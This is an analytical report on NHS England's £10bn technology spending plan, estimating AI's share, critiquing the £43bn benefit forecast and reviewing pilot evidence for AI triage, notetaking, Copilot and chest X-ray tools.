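| Adding Copilot | £1.03bn | 10% |
| Adding Operational Excellence and the data platform | £1.37bn | 14% |
| Adding Transforming and Connecting Care | £2.47bn | 25% |
| Alternative: the two largest programmes counted whole | £5bn | 50% |

About 10% is the most reasonable central estimate of AI's share, because it covers the three AI products NHS England named in July and little else. The true share could be much higher or lower.

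The notetaking figure may be too high. If half of Frontline Productivity pays for training and redesign, and £801 million is capital, only about £450 million remains over four years for subscriptions and everything else, assuming that spending on training and redesign does not itself count as capital. Three years of notetaking at £200 million a year would cost £600 million. The £200 million may therefore include the cost of introducing the software. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer of NHS England and DHSC, told the Lords committee that less advanced trusts would receive money, expertise and help with change, while trusts such as Manchester could manage by themselves, which gives this explanation some support. Spending could also fall after the first year if trusts take over the subscriptions, or rise as the software spreads from outpatient clinics to the rest of the NHS.

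The £250 million figure for AI triage is even less reliable. The tool should reach about 200,000 patients in its next stage and become available to all NHS App users only in April 2028. Most of its national running costs would therefore fall in the last of the programme's three years, so the figure seems high.

### Why the definition matters so much

The difference between 10% and 14% depends on how one classifies data systems. The Federated Data Platform mainly brings existing data together, but Thompson told the committee that its use of "AI and machine learning" to help run hospitals was one of three current needs his team was addressing. Someone who accepts his description could count the whole platform as AI, or only the parts that make predictions. NHS England does not publish a separate cost for those parts.

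Automation is similarly hard to classify. Software that copies a patient's details from one form to another may follow fixed rules or use a language model to interpret the form. NHS England groups "AI and automation" in its account of Operational Excellence but lists process automation under Core Infrastructure without mentioning AI. The estimate above includes "AI and automation" but excludes process automation, a distinction based on little more than NHS England's wording.

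Spending on notetaking will also become harder to separate out. A trust that follows NHS England's preference and buys notetaking as an extra feature of its existing EPR may pay one combined bill. Its accounts would then record the notetaking as spending on patient records, and a later survey of AI spending could miss it.

The largest step before the final row, from 14% to 25%, comes from treating the Single Patient Record as AI. That would be generous, since a shared record is useful to a doctor with no AI tools. But the Treasury listed it under AI in 2025, and many AI tools will work better with complete records. The second reason would also apply to fast hospital networks and modern computers. Matthew Hopkins, a director of the NHS Alliance, said in response to the X-ray announcement that every organisation needs "the infrastructure, connectivity and training" to use such tools safely.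 Counting everything that AI depends on as AI spending would include nearly all of the £10 billion.

Only a definition that broad could justify the headline of a report in the trade magazine National Health Executive, *NHS accelerates £10bn AI rollout to modernise care*, which attributes the whole sum to AI. The central estimate for the AI tools is about £1 billion, which better fits Thompson's description of the NHS as being "in the foothills of using AI".

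## How the £41 billion benefit estimate is made

In July 2026, NHS England said it expected its technology plans to produce £41 billion of benefits over ten years, but did not explain the figure. Six weeks later, its paper *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* raised the figure to £43 billion by March 2036 and broke it down by programme. Most of the total is staff time that new systems should free, valued at what the staff cost. Much less is money that the NHS could spend on something else. NHS England also cut its estimates heavily to allow for uncertainty, most of all for the programme that pays for AI notetaking.

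It attributed the £2 billion rise to routine updating as new evidence arrives, but did not show which programmes had changed.

### The seven components

| Programme | Estimated benefit | Number of benefits | Confidence | Minimum before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-facing services | £15.9bn | 71 | 20% to 95% | £16.7bn |
| Frontline Productivity | £15.3bn | 36 | 2% to 30% | £51.0bn |
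| Transforming and Connecting Care | £5.7bn | 49 | 5% to 70% | £8.1bn |
| Core Infrastructure | £4.8bn | 19 | 30% to 90% | £5.3bn |
| Federated Data Platform | £782m | 43 | 20% to 70% | £1.1bn |
| Establishing Operational Excellence | £739m | 38 | 10% to 90% | £0.8bn |
| Cyber Improvement | £135m | 5 | 60% | £0.2bn |
| Total | £43.4bn | 261 | 2% to 95% | £83bn |

The confidence percentage is the share of a modelled benefit that NHS England counts. The last column shows an unofficial figure: each programme's estimate divided by the highest percentage in its range. This gives the smallest modelled benefit the analysts could have started from.

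Two programmes account for 72% of the total. Frontline Productivity's benefits average £425 million each, nearly twice the average in people-facing services, but NHS England has far less confidence in them.

The £41 billion total includes Core Infrastructure, which was still awaiting final approval in August. Without it, the total falls to £38.6 billion. The Federated Data Platform's £782 million covers only the five years to March 2031, so a ten-year figure would probably be higher. The cyber programme should also reduce expected losses from attacks by about £1.2 billion over ten years, but NHS England left that sum out because it does not class a lower risk as a benefit.

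### From saved minutes to a sum in pounds

NHS England states that it followed HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the government's rules for estimating the costs and benefits of public spending. The calculation has five steps:

1. Analysts estimate a physical change and put a price on it. They multiply hours saved by the hourly cost of the staff, bed days by the cost of a bed day, and tonnes of carbon by a standard carbon price.
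2. They raise the expected costs to correct for optimism bias, the tendency of planners to expect projects to be cheaper, quicker and more useful than they turn out to be. This step matters to the case for spending the money, but it does not change the £43 billion, which contains no costs.
3. They multiply each benefit by its confidence percentage.
4. They phase the benefit in, because staff take time to adopt a new system.
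5. They discount later years, so that a benefit in 2035 counts for less than the same benefit in 2027.

An invented example shows how much each step matters. Suppose a new tool saves each of 10,000 clinicians 100 hours a year, and an hour of a clinician's time costs £50. In full use, the tool is worth £50 million a year. Suppose the assessors give it a confidence of 20%, which reduces this to £10 million a year, and expect staff to take four years to adopt it fully. Only the discount factors below are real, and they come from HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026).

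| Year | Share of staff using it | Benefit after 20% confidence | Discount factor | Value counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | £0 | 1.0000 | £0 |
| 1 | 25% | £2.5m | 0.9662 | £2.4m |
| 2 | 50% | £5.0m | 0.9335 | £4.7m |
| 3 | 75% | £7.5m | 0.9019 | £6.8m |
| 4 | 100% | £10.0m | 0.8714 | £8.7m |
| 5 | 100% | £10.0m | 0.8420 | £8.4m |
| 6 | 100% | £10.0m | 0.8135 | £8.1m |
| 7 | 100% | £10.0m | 0.7860 | £7.9m |
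| 8 | 100% | £10.0m | 0.7594 | £7.6m |
| 9 | 100% | £10.0m | 0.7337 | £7.3m |
| Total | | £75.0m | | £61.9m |

Ten years of full use would be worth £500 million at face value, but the published total includes £61.9 million. Confidence makes by far the largest difference. With the same expected hours saved, the tool would contribute £6 million at 2% confidence and £93 million at 30%.

HM Treasury wants public bodies to base these percentage adjustments on their own record of how far earlier forecasts for similar projects differed from what happened. Where a body has no such record, it can use standard values from Treasury guidance. NHS England instead describes using "experienced project assessors and workshops" to put a value on each cost and benefit. It calls the results prudent and conservative, and they may be, but they are expert judgements that outsiders cannot check against past projects.

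### Discounting is not inflation

Under the Treasury rules that NHS England followed, analysts first remove general inflation, so that every year's figures are in the same prices. They then discount at 3.5% a year, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. NHS England wrongly explains discounting as a way "to remove the effects of inflation", which the first step has already done.

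The 3.5% discount rate consists of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the chance that a catastrophe makes the plan irrelevant, and 2% because people will probably be richer in future and so value an extra pound less. It does not include inflation. The rate was under review in 2026, according to *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*. A new rate would change the £43 billion figure even if nothing changed in the NHS.

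NHS England's mistake may not affect the total. The analysts probably priced staff time at today's wages throughout, which already excludes inflation, so only the explanation would be wrong. But if they raised wages by 2% a year for inflation and then applied only the 3.5% discount, the hypothetical tool would be valued at £69.1 million instead of £61.9 million, about 12% too high. An error in the same proportion would account for roughly £4.5 billion of the £43 billion.

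The Treasury discounts effects on life and health at a separate rate of 1.5%, reasoning that a year of healthy life is worth no less to a richer person. Some of the 261 benefits, such as preventing illness, are health effects. NHS England did not specify which rate it used for them, but the choice probably makes little difference because so much of the total comes from staff time.

### What a confidence of 2% to 30% means

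NHS England acknowledges that it is less confident about "more innovative services", such as AI notetaking and AI triage, "for which the evidence base is weaker". It also says patients expect the NHS to adopt these technologies quickly. It has not published a benefit figure for either tool, so nobody can work out how much of the £43 billion depends on AI.

Notetaking belongs to Frontline Productivity, where no benefit has a confidence above 30%, so at most 30p of each pound of estimated savings from notetaking was counted in the total. Triage belongs to people-facing services, where no benefit has a confidence below 20%. Three of the five benefits that NHS England lists under triage come from patients referring themselves to services, which does not require AI.

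NHS England reduced its estimate of every benefit in Frontline Productivity by at least 70%. Across all seven programmes, it removed at least £40 billion, almost half of the benefits its models produced. The estimate therefore already allows for the objection that these tools rarely achieve what their suppliers promise. NHS England also cites a 2025 government review of digital spending, which found that Green Book methods require unrealistic certainty about digital projects before they begin.

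But the same percentages imply that the estimates were very large before they were discounted. Since no benefit was counted at more than 30%, the analysts must have started from at least £51 billion to reach £15.3 billion. That is an average of £5.1 billion a year, or 2.5% of this year's £205.2 billion day-to-day limit, from a programme with a budget of about £2.5 billion in the March plan. If the average confidence were 15%, the starting figure would be £102 billion. NHS England counted only a fiftieth of the estimated value of a benefit with 2% confidence, and it is fair to ask why such a benefit is in a business case at all.

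A low percentage also makes the total sensitive to small changes in opinion. If assessors lowered average confidence from 15% to 10%, Frontline Productivity would lose a third of its value, about £5 billion. Few people could be sure which percentage is right.

The meaning of the percentages is uncertain. A 2% confidence might mean a one in 50 chance that the benefit appears, or an expectation that 2% of it will. It might also include a deduction for the contribution of other programmes, like the combined factor of 3.5% that DHSC used in one of its estimates for the Single Patient Record.

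Two other weaknesses affect the whole total. The Treasury asks for a range around a central estimate, but NHS England published a single figure. Many of the benefits could also fail together, so the real range is probably wide. Layla Moran, who chairs the Health and Social Care Committee, told James Murray in July that many clinicians would respond to his plans by complaining that the wi-fi does not work. On a ward with poor wi-fi, notetaking, electronic prescribing and shared records would all save less time than planned.

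The benefits may also overlap. Notetaking, faster connections and shared records are all expected to reduce doctors' paperwork, so the same time saving could be counted more than once. DHSC deducted for overlap in its Single Patient Record figures, but NHS England does not mention any such deduction in its account of the £43 billion.

### The Single Patient Record figures

DHSC has published its full calculations for one of the larger projects, the Single Patient Record. On 1 June 2026 the government announced that the record would save the NHS £20 million and 500,000 clinical hours a year. It also expected 20,000 fewer visits to A&E (hospital emergency departments) and 6,000 fewer hospital admissions. Three weeks later, DHSC's *Estimated impact of the introduction of the single patient record* (2026) described these figures as "illustrative estimates, not based on detailed analysis". They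 apply once the record is fully working, by March 2031.

The hours come from a chain of multiplications:

- 150,000 doctors each work 2,080 hours a year, which is 40 hours a week with no holidays.
- They spend 16% of that time on administration, a share taken from a study of doctors in the United States.
- The record cuts their administration by 5%, which is an assumption.
- DHSC then halves the result for confidence, halves it again because other programmes deserve some of the credit, and takes off a fifth for variation across the country.

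The answer is 499,200 hours. That is about three hours and 20 minutes a year for each doctor, or four minutes a week.

The £20 million saving is based on 237 million medication errors a year. DHSC values each at £8.88, the average cost of a prescription, and assumes that the record prevents 5% of them. It then multiplies by 40% for national variation and by 50% for confidence, which gives £21 million. DHSC's list of assumptions describes the variation step as a 40% reduction, but multiplying by 40% is a 60% reduction. A 40% reduction would give a saving of about £32 million.

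These sums are small beside the £5.7 billion that NHS England expects from Transforming and Connecting Care, the programme that contains the record. At the invented £50 an hour used above, 500,000 hours are worth £25 million a year. Adding the £20 million, and £30 million for the avoided admissions at a notional £5,000 each, gives £75 million a year. Over the five years from April 2031 to March 2036, that comes to £375 million, or about 7% of the £5.7 billion.

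The June figures cover only doctors' time, while the programme's 49 benefits also include other staff's time, the prevention of illness and a national genomic record. Some of these may also begin earlier. Even so, the great majority of the £5.7 billion must come from benefits for which nobody has published the calculations.

The timing of the record's benefits adds to the doubt. *Board Committee updates* (Bailie, 2026) reports that NHS England's technology committee found plans showing the benefits arriving in 2030, later than ministers had suggested in public. Starting then would leave about six years to earn the record's share of the £5.7 billion.

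### Freed time and money

The Green Book calls a benefit cash-releasing if it changes what a public body spends or receives. Cancelling a software contract releases cash, but saving a nurse ten minutes does not, because the nurse's pay stays the same.

NHS England does not currently count any of the productivity savings in Frontline Productivity as releasing cash. The programme's cash savings come mainly from electronic medicines systems, which reduce waste, and from cheaper software hosting. Core Infrastructure should also save cash by merging back-office IT, and the cyber programme should do so by letting trusts switch off local systems. NHS England has not published how much of the £43 billion is cash and how much is time.

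A cash saving for the NHS is not always a gain for society. One listed benefit is lower payments to GP practices whose patient lists are too long, usually because they still include people who have died or moved away. The NHS gains what the practices lose, so the Treasury would normally regard the saving as a transfer, which should either cancel out or be left out of the total.

Ministers have tended to describe the benefits as savings. When asked in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) whether the government understood the idea of spending money to save it, Murray cited the £10 billion alongside the £41 billion, then endorsed "investing up front to reduce costs overall". Most of the £41 billion would reduce costs only if the NHS employed fewer people.

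It is hard to turn saved time into a smaller workforce. Murray told the same hearing that notetaking saves a clinician 47 minutes a shift. For ten clinicians, that adds up to almost eight hours, about the length of a shift. But the time is freed a few minutes at a time across ten rotas, and a manager can cancel one clinician's shift only if the other nine can see that clinician's patients. The most realistic saving is on temporary staff, whom a trust can stop booking.

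The alternative is to treat more patients. Murray estimated by "simple maths" that notetaking in every emergency department could allow about 3.4 million more A&E consultations a year, on top of about 28 million, though he added that he would not stand by the detail in a few years' time. A&E departments already have to see everyone who comes, so extra capacity would mainly shorten waits rather than bring in more patients. Outpatient clinics could offer more appointments, provided someone schedules them and finds the rooms, nurses and scans they need. Clinicians may also use the time to finish their shifts on time, which would benefit them but not increase the number of patients treated.

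In *Productivity plan*, an update for NHS England's board, finance chief O'Mahony (2026) gives an example of what has to change. Buckinghamshire's hospitals use an automated telephone assistant, Dora, to call patients three weeks after simple cataract surgery and ask about their symptoms. The call frees a clinician's time if the hospital stops booking routine follow-ups for patients who are recovering well. If staff keep the old appointment, the hospital pays for both. O'Mahony acknowledges that this has happened too often, and that some technology has increased administrative work. She suggests that the NHS could enforce the use of new tools through the prices it pays hospitals for treatment.

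According to Bailie, NHS England's technology committee held that no significant technology investment should go ahead without a named business owner responsible for achieving the benefits. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* says the best results come from organisations that redesign their work and train their staff as well as buying systems.

Any money saved may already be committed. The Spending Review requires NHS productivity to rise by 2% a year, against a historical average of about 0.6%. O'Mahony values this at £17 billion of savings and describes 2% as the minimum needed to treat enough patients within the agreed budget. The government is therefore already counting on these gains. Technology is supposed to supply part of them, so the £17 billion and the £43 billion overlap, and adding them together would count some of the gains twice.

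Spending may also not fall in the longer term. The government's impact statement for its 10 Year Health Plan, quoted in techUK's *Government 10 Year Health Plan impact statement*, warns that a new technology can raise total spending by making treatment suitable for more people. Studies reviewed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributed between 10% and 75% of the growth in health spending to technological progress. These estimates cover drugs and scanners as well as software, so they apply only loosely to notetaking. They are more relevant to AI triage, because making it easier to ask for help may bring in people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

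The NHS now has a way to see whether freed time turns into care. In February 2026 it began publishing monthly productivity figures for each trust, including how far technology contributes, according to Digital Health News' *NHS productivity data to track trusts’ digital and tech adoption* (2026). The measure divides the amount of treatment by inflation-adjusted spending, so saved time improves the figure only if a trust treats more people or spends less. O'Mahony points out that technology that keeps people out of hospital reduces activity and can make productivity appear to fall.

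### Why £43 billion divided by £10 billion is not a return

A proper benefit-cost ratio divides all the benefits of a proposal by all its costs to society, with both in constant prices, discounted and covering the same activities and years. The £43 billion and the £10 billion do not match in that way, so dividing one by the other to get £4.30 of benefit for every pound does not give a proper ratio.

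The estimate counts benefits up to March 2036, but the £10 billion runs out in March 2029, and trusts will still have to pay for notetaking subscriptions and support after that. If the programme's revenue spending, about £2 billion a year, continued until 2036, the total cost after discounting would be about £21 billion, and the ratio of benefits to costs would fall from 4.3 to about 2. That probably overstates the later costs, because some of the revenue pays for one-off work such as training, but leaving them out altogether certainly understates the total.

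The costs and benefits also cover different activities. The £43 billion covers only the national technology portfolio. The capital budget that UK Parliament records includes almost £1.6 billion for live services, diagnostics and health research data, none of which appears among the seven components. Removing such items from the costs would improve the ratio, but adding trusts' own contributions, in matched funding and staff hours spent on training, would worsen it.

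The Treasury compares each proposal with business as usual, meaning what would have happened anyway. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the £10 billion continues spending at its old rate, and the Federated Data Platform was running before the programme began. A fair ratio would compare the extra benefits with the extra cost, and neither figure is public. NHS England must include costs adjusted for optimism bias in its business cases, but it has released only the benefits.

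Obtaining the benefits may also cost more than £10 billion. The Health Foundation estimates that digitising health and social care would cost £21 billion over five years, including £14.75 billion for England, according to Digital Health News' *Estimated £21bn over five years needed to digitise health and care*. England's share is slightly less per year than the programme will spend, but it lasts two years longer. The foundation's Malte Gerhold urged the government to "fund the change not just the tech".

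HM Treasury tells officials not to approve or reject a proposal because its ratio of benefits to costs is above or below some threshold, and to use ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. Even a correct ratio of 4.3 would therefore not show that the NHS should buy notetaking software before repairing a hospital roof.

### The forecast of March 2026

The unpublished delivery plan of March 2026 contained an earlier version of the estimate. Digital Health reported a ten-year productivity benefit of £36.6 billion in one passage and £36.8 billion in another, without explaining the difference. The July figure of £41 billion is about 12% higher, and the August figure of £43 billion is about 17% higher.

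The increase may reflect changes in what was counted rather than greater optimism about the technology. The March figure counted savings in clinical time, administrative time and operating costs. The August total also includes better health, the prevention of illness and lower carbon emissions. NHS England had also changed the list of programmes. It is unclear whether the March figure was discounted or adjusted for confidence.

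The March plan shows when the benefits are expected, which NHS England left out in August. It forecasts £8.2 billion in the first four years, only slightly more than the planned spending of £7.4 billion. The other £28 billion or so would come in the following six years, at more than twice the yearly rate. Over three-quarters of the benefit therefore depends on what trusts do after 2030, when the present budgets will have ended.

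The £8.2 billion was supposed to meet 49% of the productivity targets in the 10 Year Health Plan, which implies a target of about £16.7 billion, very close to O'Mahony's £17 billion. The two figures cover slightly different years, but the government has probably been relying on technology for about half of the savings it has already built into the NHS budget.

The plan called AI notetaking a "no regrets" priority because the technology was mature and the productivity case proven. It attributed much of the expected savings to notetaking, better use of patient records and automation. Five months later, NHS England listed notetaking among the services with weaker evidence and counted at most 30% of its modelled value. These descriptions are consistent only if "proven" means that the software saves clinicians time where hospitals have tested it, and the doubt is about how much of that time the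 NHS as a whole will put to use.

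## What pilots and trials of the AI tools found

Of the AI tools in the July 2026 rollout, notetaking has the best evidence. Researchers timed more than 100 clinicians with and without it, and found that they spent less of each consultation typing when they used it. Whether this lets hospitals treat many more patients is much less certain. NHS England has released one main result for AI triage, from one GP practice. The savings claimed for Microsoft Copilot are based on staff's own reports, and official estimates of how much time AI saves on chest X-rays differ.

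### AI triage at one Sussex practice

Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural GP practice in East Sussex with 23,000 patients and four sites, ran the trial that NHS England cites. Rob Thompson told the Science and Technology Committee that the practice bought the technology itself and that NHS England then helped it run the trial.

According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool summarises patients' answers and any photos, and a clinician reviews the summary before the practice phones or texts them with the next step. NHS England says the tool can also direct patients itself. This carries more risk, because a patient it wrongly sends to self-care may never reach a clinician who could spot the mistake.

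NHS England reported that 29% fewer people were queuing on the phone and that patients were as satisfied as before. Thompson put the fall at 30% and said it applied to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday mornings. Neither mentioned a comparison practice, so the figure presumably compares the same practice before and after it introduced the tool. Any other change over that time, such as an extra receptionist or a quieter season, would also affect the result.

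If 29 of every 100 callers use the app instead, the phone queue gets shorter, but the practice still has 100 requests to deal with.

The queue can also shrink by a much larger percentage than the number of calls. In the standard textbook model of a single phone line that is busy 90% of the time, about eight callers are waiting on average. Cutting calls by 3.5% reduces that to fewer than six, a fall of 29%. A real practice on a Monday morning is more complicated than the model, but a fairly small change in how patients make contact could have produced the Sussex result.

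According to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, NHS England did not publish how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice had less work overall. It also published no safety results. The most useful safety result would be how often the tool gave patients with urgent problems advice suited to minor ones, which researchers could learn only by following up the patients. The local health board's notice, NHS Surrey and Sussex's *AI tool trialled in Sussex among those accelerated by the NHS*, repeats the national figures and adds no others.

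Wealden Ridge may also be unusually keen on the technology. In March 2026 Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, said NHS England was piloting AI triage with "a couple of GP practices" that were already buying such tools, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Many patients elsewhere may not want it. In a Health Foundation survey, 49% of respondents said they would use the feature.

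### From 23,000 patients to every app user

The next stage will offer AI triage to about 200,000 people in London by July 2027. Thompson told the Lords committee that this would provide "a larger base of evidence" before the national rollout, planned for April 2028. The London group is almost nine times the size of the Sussex practice but only 0.5% of the 41 million people who use the app.

The larger group matters most for safety. If the tool made one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 uses and each patient used it once, there would be about two mistakes in Sussex, 20 in London and 4,100 across England. A practice could easily miss two or put them down to bad luck, but 20 should reveal a pattern if someone is looking for one. If London finishes on time, NHS England will have about nine months to study the results and fix any problems.

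The University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe are also evaluating AI triage, in a nine-month study they expect to finish by the end of January 2027. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the study, describes the existing evidence as limited, especially for general practice, because most studies took place in hospitals. Earlier digital symptom checkers were roughly 48% to 90% accurate. Some mistakes leave urgent patients waiting, while others send people with minor problems to A&E, so a tool that shortens a GP's phone queue could lengthen waits in A&E.

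Shaw and colleagues will interview patients and experts, talk to primary care staff as they work, and hold workshops. This should show why a tool works in some practices but not others, and who it excludes. They note that online forms can time out or be too difficult for people with poor eyesight or limited use of their hands. They also plan to propose a way to monitor AI triage. The study examines how practices use the tools and is not designed to measure how often the tools make mistakes.

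A second Oxford project comes closer to measuring effects. The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences and the supplier Visiba are testing AI triage at Wealden Ridge, with £709,630 of public research money. Their system adds information from the patient's medical record, because two people with the same symptoms may need different care. It is unclear whether the 29% result came from this system. The researchers will examine waits for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money. The project ends in August 2027, a month after the London stage is due to finish, and it too involves only one GP partnership.

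A study of a different product, Patchs, has the most informative design. It is comparing 20 practices that add an AI triage feature with 20 that do not, before and after the change, according to the study register ISRCTN. If both groups start handling urgent requests faster, something other than AI is probably responsible. The register shows no results yet.

More than 200 practices and practice networks, covering about three million patients, already used another product, Smart Triage, according to Digital Health News' *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. Use on that scale suggests that practices can make AI triage work day to day, but these figures don't measure how often the software sends patients to the wrong place.

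### AI notetaking and time with patients

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, led the main NHS study of notetaking. Between May 2024 and April 2025 its researchers tested software from Tortus, a British start-up, in hospitals, a GP surgery, a mental health service and the London Ambulance Service. The results appear in Great Ormond Street's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

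Observers sat in on consultations by 104 clinicians at five sites. They timed each clinician with about ten patients before the software arrived and about ten afterwards, which gave 2,095 usable observations. Time counted as "direct care" when the clinician was talking to or examining the patient and doing nothing else. The median share of direct care rose by 16.5 percentage points, from 70.0% to 86.5%. This is a relative rise of 23.6%, which NHS England describes as "nearly a quarter more" time with patients.

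The increase in minutes is smaller because the median consultation also shortened, from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. Applying the two shares to those lengths gives roughly 12.9 minutes of direct care before and 14.6 minutes after, a rise of about 13%. Much of that rise is better attention rather than extra contact, because the observers did not count time when a doctor typed while listening to the patient as direct care.

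The timings also leave out work clinicians did after the patient left. A doctor who finished the consultation sooner but then spent three minutes correcting the AI's note would still appear to have saved time. In interviews, many clinicians said they finished their letters far sooner, sometimes within days instead of weeks. One said the work took longer because they had to reconcile the AI's summary with a familiar template. The study therefore supports NHS England's claim that AI notetaking reduces administration, but its most careful measurements cover only part of that work.

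The clinicians volunteered rather than being randomly assigned to use the tool, everyone went through the "before" stage first, and the observers knew when the software was on. People who expect a tool to help may work differently while someone is watching them try it. The hospital had also been working with Tortus since 2023, and the company's staff took part in the project. The change of 16.5 points is still too large to dismiss, but it could be smaller among clinicians who did not ask for the software.

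Patients noticed little difference between appointments with and without the software. They were very positive about both, which left little room for improvement. Only about a third of patients completed the survey at the "before" stage, and about a quarter did at the later stage.

At some sites the software was not connected to the electronic patient record, and clinicians complained about this. The main NHS study therefore partly tested the standalone arrangement that NHS England now advises against and that Thompson told Digital Health "doesn't work". Integrated products may do better, but trusts will need to take new measurements to know by how much.

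### St George's and the 9,000 extra consultations

The saving of 47 minutes a shift that James Murray quoted to MPs comes from a pilot in the A&E department of St George's Hospital in south London. The pilot was part of the Great Ormond Street study. The estimate of 9,000 extra A&E consultations a day is based on data from the same 24 clinicians, so the two figures are not independent evidence.

The ambulance service and St George's collected their own data, because observers could not follow every patient there.

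| Setting | Clinicians | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five observed sites | 104 | Same clinicians, before | Consultations fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes |
| St George's A&E | 24 | Before the software | Patients per shift rose from 9.10 to 10.36 |
| Ambulance service, by phone | 11 | Colleagues in the same month | Assessments took 15 minutes instead of 17 |
| Ambulance crews | 7 | Previous three months | Time at the scene fell from 44 to 41 minutes |

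Economists at the York Health Economics Consortium calculated the 47 minutes by multiplying a saving of about six minutes per patient by about eight patients per shift. The hospital's data show a slightly larger saving of seven minutes on the first note and about nine patients per shift, so the published figure is not obviously too high.

The rise in patients seen is more impressive because it is the result hospitals want, but only 24 of the department's 90 clinicians used the software. If the number of arrivals stayed the same, those 24 may have seen patients whom their colleagues would otherwise have treated. A fair test would compare the whole department's output with and without the software, adjusting for arrivals and staffing.

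The ambulance results show that saving time does not always allow crews to treat more patients. Crews spent three minutes less at the scene with patients they took to hospital, but the number of patients per shift fell by 0.7%. A crew that finishes early may still have to wait for the next call.

For the national estimate, the economists assumed that clinicians could use 80% of the time saved to see more patients. This gave about 0.84 extra patients per shift, which the summary rounds up to one. They multiplied the unrounded figure by England's 11,055 full-time equivalent A&E doctors to get 9,259 extra attendances a day.

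That total is right only if every A&E doctor in England works every day of the year. The economists assumed 220 working days, so about 6,700 of the doctors would be at work on an average day, and they could see about 5,600 extra patients. The study's annual figures give the same daily figure. The economists valued the extra capacity at £659 million a year and each attendance at £323.47, which implies about two million attendances a year, or 5,600 a day.

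James Murray's estimate of 3.4 million extra A&E consultations a year appears to repeat the error, since 9,259 multiplied by 365 is 3.38 million. On the study's assumptions, his figure is about two-thirds too high. Even the corrected figure assumes that other hospitals would match one hospital's results, and the economists warned that they might not.

The published evidence for Manchester is thinner. Preet Kaur Gill told the Lords committee that trials at the city's main trust "suggested" a saving of around five minutes per patient, but she gave no number of clinicians, comparison group or method. Five minutes is more than three times the fall in median consultation length at the five observed sites, though it may include work done after the patient leaves. Thompson told the same hearing that AI notetaking saves two to three minutes of a ten-minute outpatient consultation, and 30% to 50%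 of a clinician's time in A&E. He gave no source. The A&E figure would be extraordinary if it covered all of a clinician's time. He probably meant something closer to time spent on documentation, which the software roughly halved at St George's.

### Randomised trials and errors in notes

Randomised trials in the United States have found smaller time savings. In a study published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health in California randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI notetakers or to their usual methods. Doctors using Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both groups used the software in only about a third of their appointments, so its effect in those appointments could be larger.

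In a second American trial, researchers at the University of Wisconsin gave AI notetaking to 66 clinicians in a random order and found that it reduced exhaustion from work. Clinicians at Great Ormond Street also reported less mental effort and stress. The benefit to staff is therefore better established than the benefit to waiting lists. The time savings are harder to compare, because the American researchers used the record system's logs and the British team used observers with a timing app. American doctors also write notes partly for billing, and the products were different. Still, the American savings of between nothing and a tenth of writing time were much smaller than the halving reported at St George's.

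The NHS study cannot show how often AI notes contain mistakes. Great Ormond Street had tried to score the quality of notes and letters in two earlier tests. In the first, with actors playing patients, the share of notes rated good or very good rose from 43% to 100%. In the second, in real clinics, quality did not improve consistently, and the assessors often disagreed about the same document. The team then dropped the scoring and asked clinicians for their opinions.

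Those clinicians described errors as rare but worrying. The software sometimes invented a diagnosis or misattributed a symptom or treatment. It was also poor at recording the absence of a symptom, such as "no weight loss", which a later doctor may need to know to rule out cancer. Some notes left out important detail when a patient had several problems. But the software also sometimes recorded details of a patient's medicines that the clinician had forgotten.

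In the UCLA trial, doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild safety incident. The NHS relies on clinicians to check each note before approving it, but one clinician interviewed feared that busy colleagues would paste the text across without checking it. The risk may grow as the software improves, because people tend to check less carefully when they rarely find errors.

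To count the errors, researchers would have to compare a sample of notes with what people said. Tortus's software automatically deletes its data after a short time, which reassured patients and clinicians. Researchers would therefore need consent to keep some recordings for longer.

### Microsoft Copilot and two days a month

NHS England said that staff in a trial of Copilot spent an average of two fewer days a month on administration, but did not say how it measured the saving. The figure closely matches a result that the government announced in October 2025, after more than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations had tried the assistant. They reported saving an average of 43 minutes a day, which adds up to a little over 14 hours, or about two days, over 20 working days.

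The 43-minute figure came from participants' own reports, not from timing their work. People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken another way. They may remember the email Copilot drafted in seconds and forget the report they had to rewrite. Staff who like the tool may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

Other parts of government have reported smaller time savings. In a late 2024 trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. The NHS figure, also self-reported, may be higher because NHS staff have more routine paperwork that Copilot can handle, or because the two groups estimated differently.

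The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial at about the same time and also watched some staff carry out set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster than colleagues without it, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and with more mistakes. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made its staff more productive.

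The claim that Copilot saves two days a month is the least well supported of the time savings in the July announcement, because nobody appears to have checked it against staff's actual work. Copilot probably helps with some writing, but NHS England is giving it to more than 500,000 people based on that claim.

### Chest X-rays

The chest X-ray software is further along than the other tools. Gill told the Lords committee that it covered about 66 acute and specialist trusts and helped radiologists analyse scans in around four days, down from six.

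A month earlier, the government's announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* had cited "early data" showing an average of four days, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". The eight-day figure covers only complex cases, while the four-day average seems to cover all scans, though it could also be for complex ones alone. In the same announcement, the minister Ian Murray left out the qualification and spoke of patients getting an answer "in 4 days instead of 8". The earlier average for all patients may have been six days, in which case the typical saving is two days, not four. Neither source gives the number of scans behind the averages or the dates they cover.

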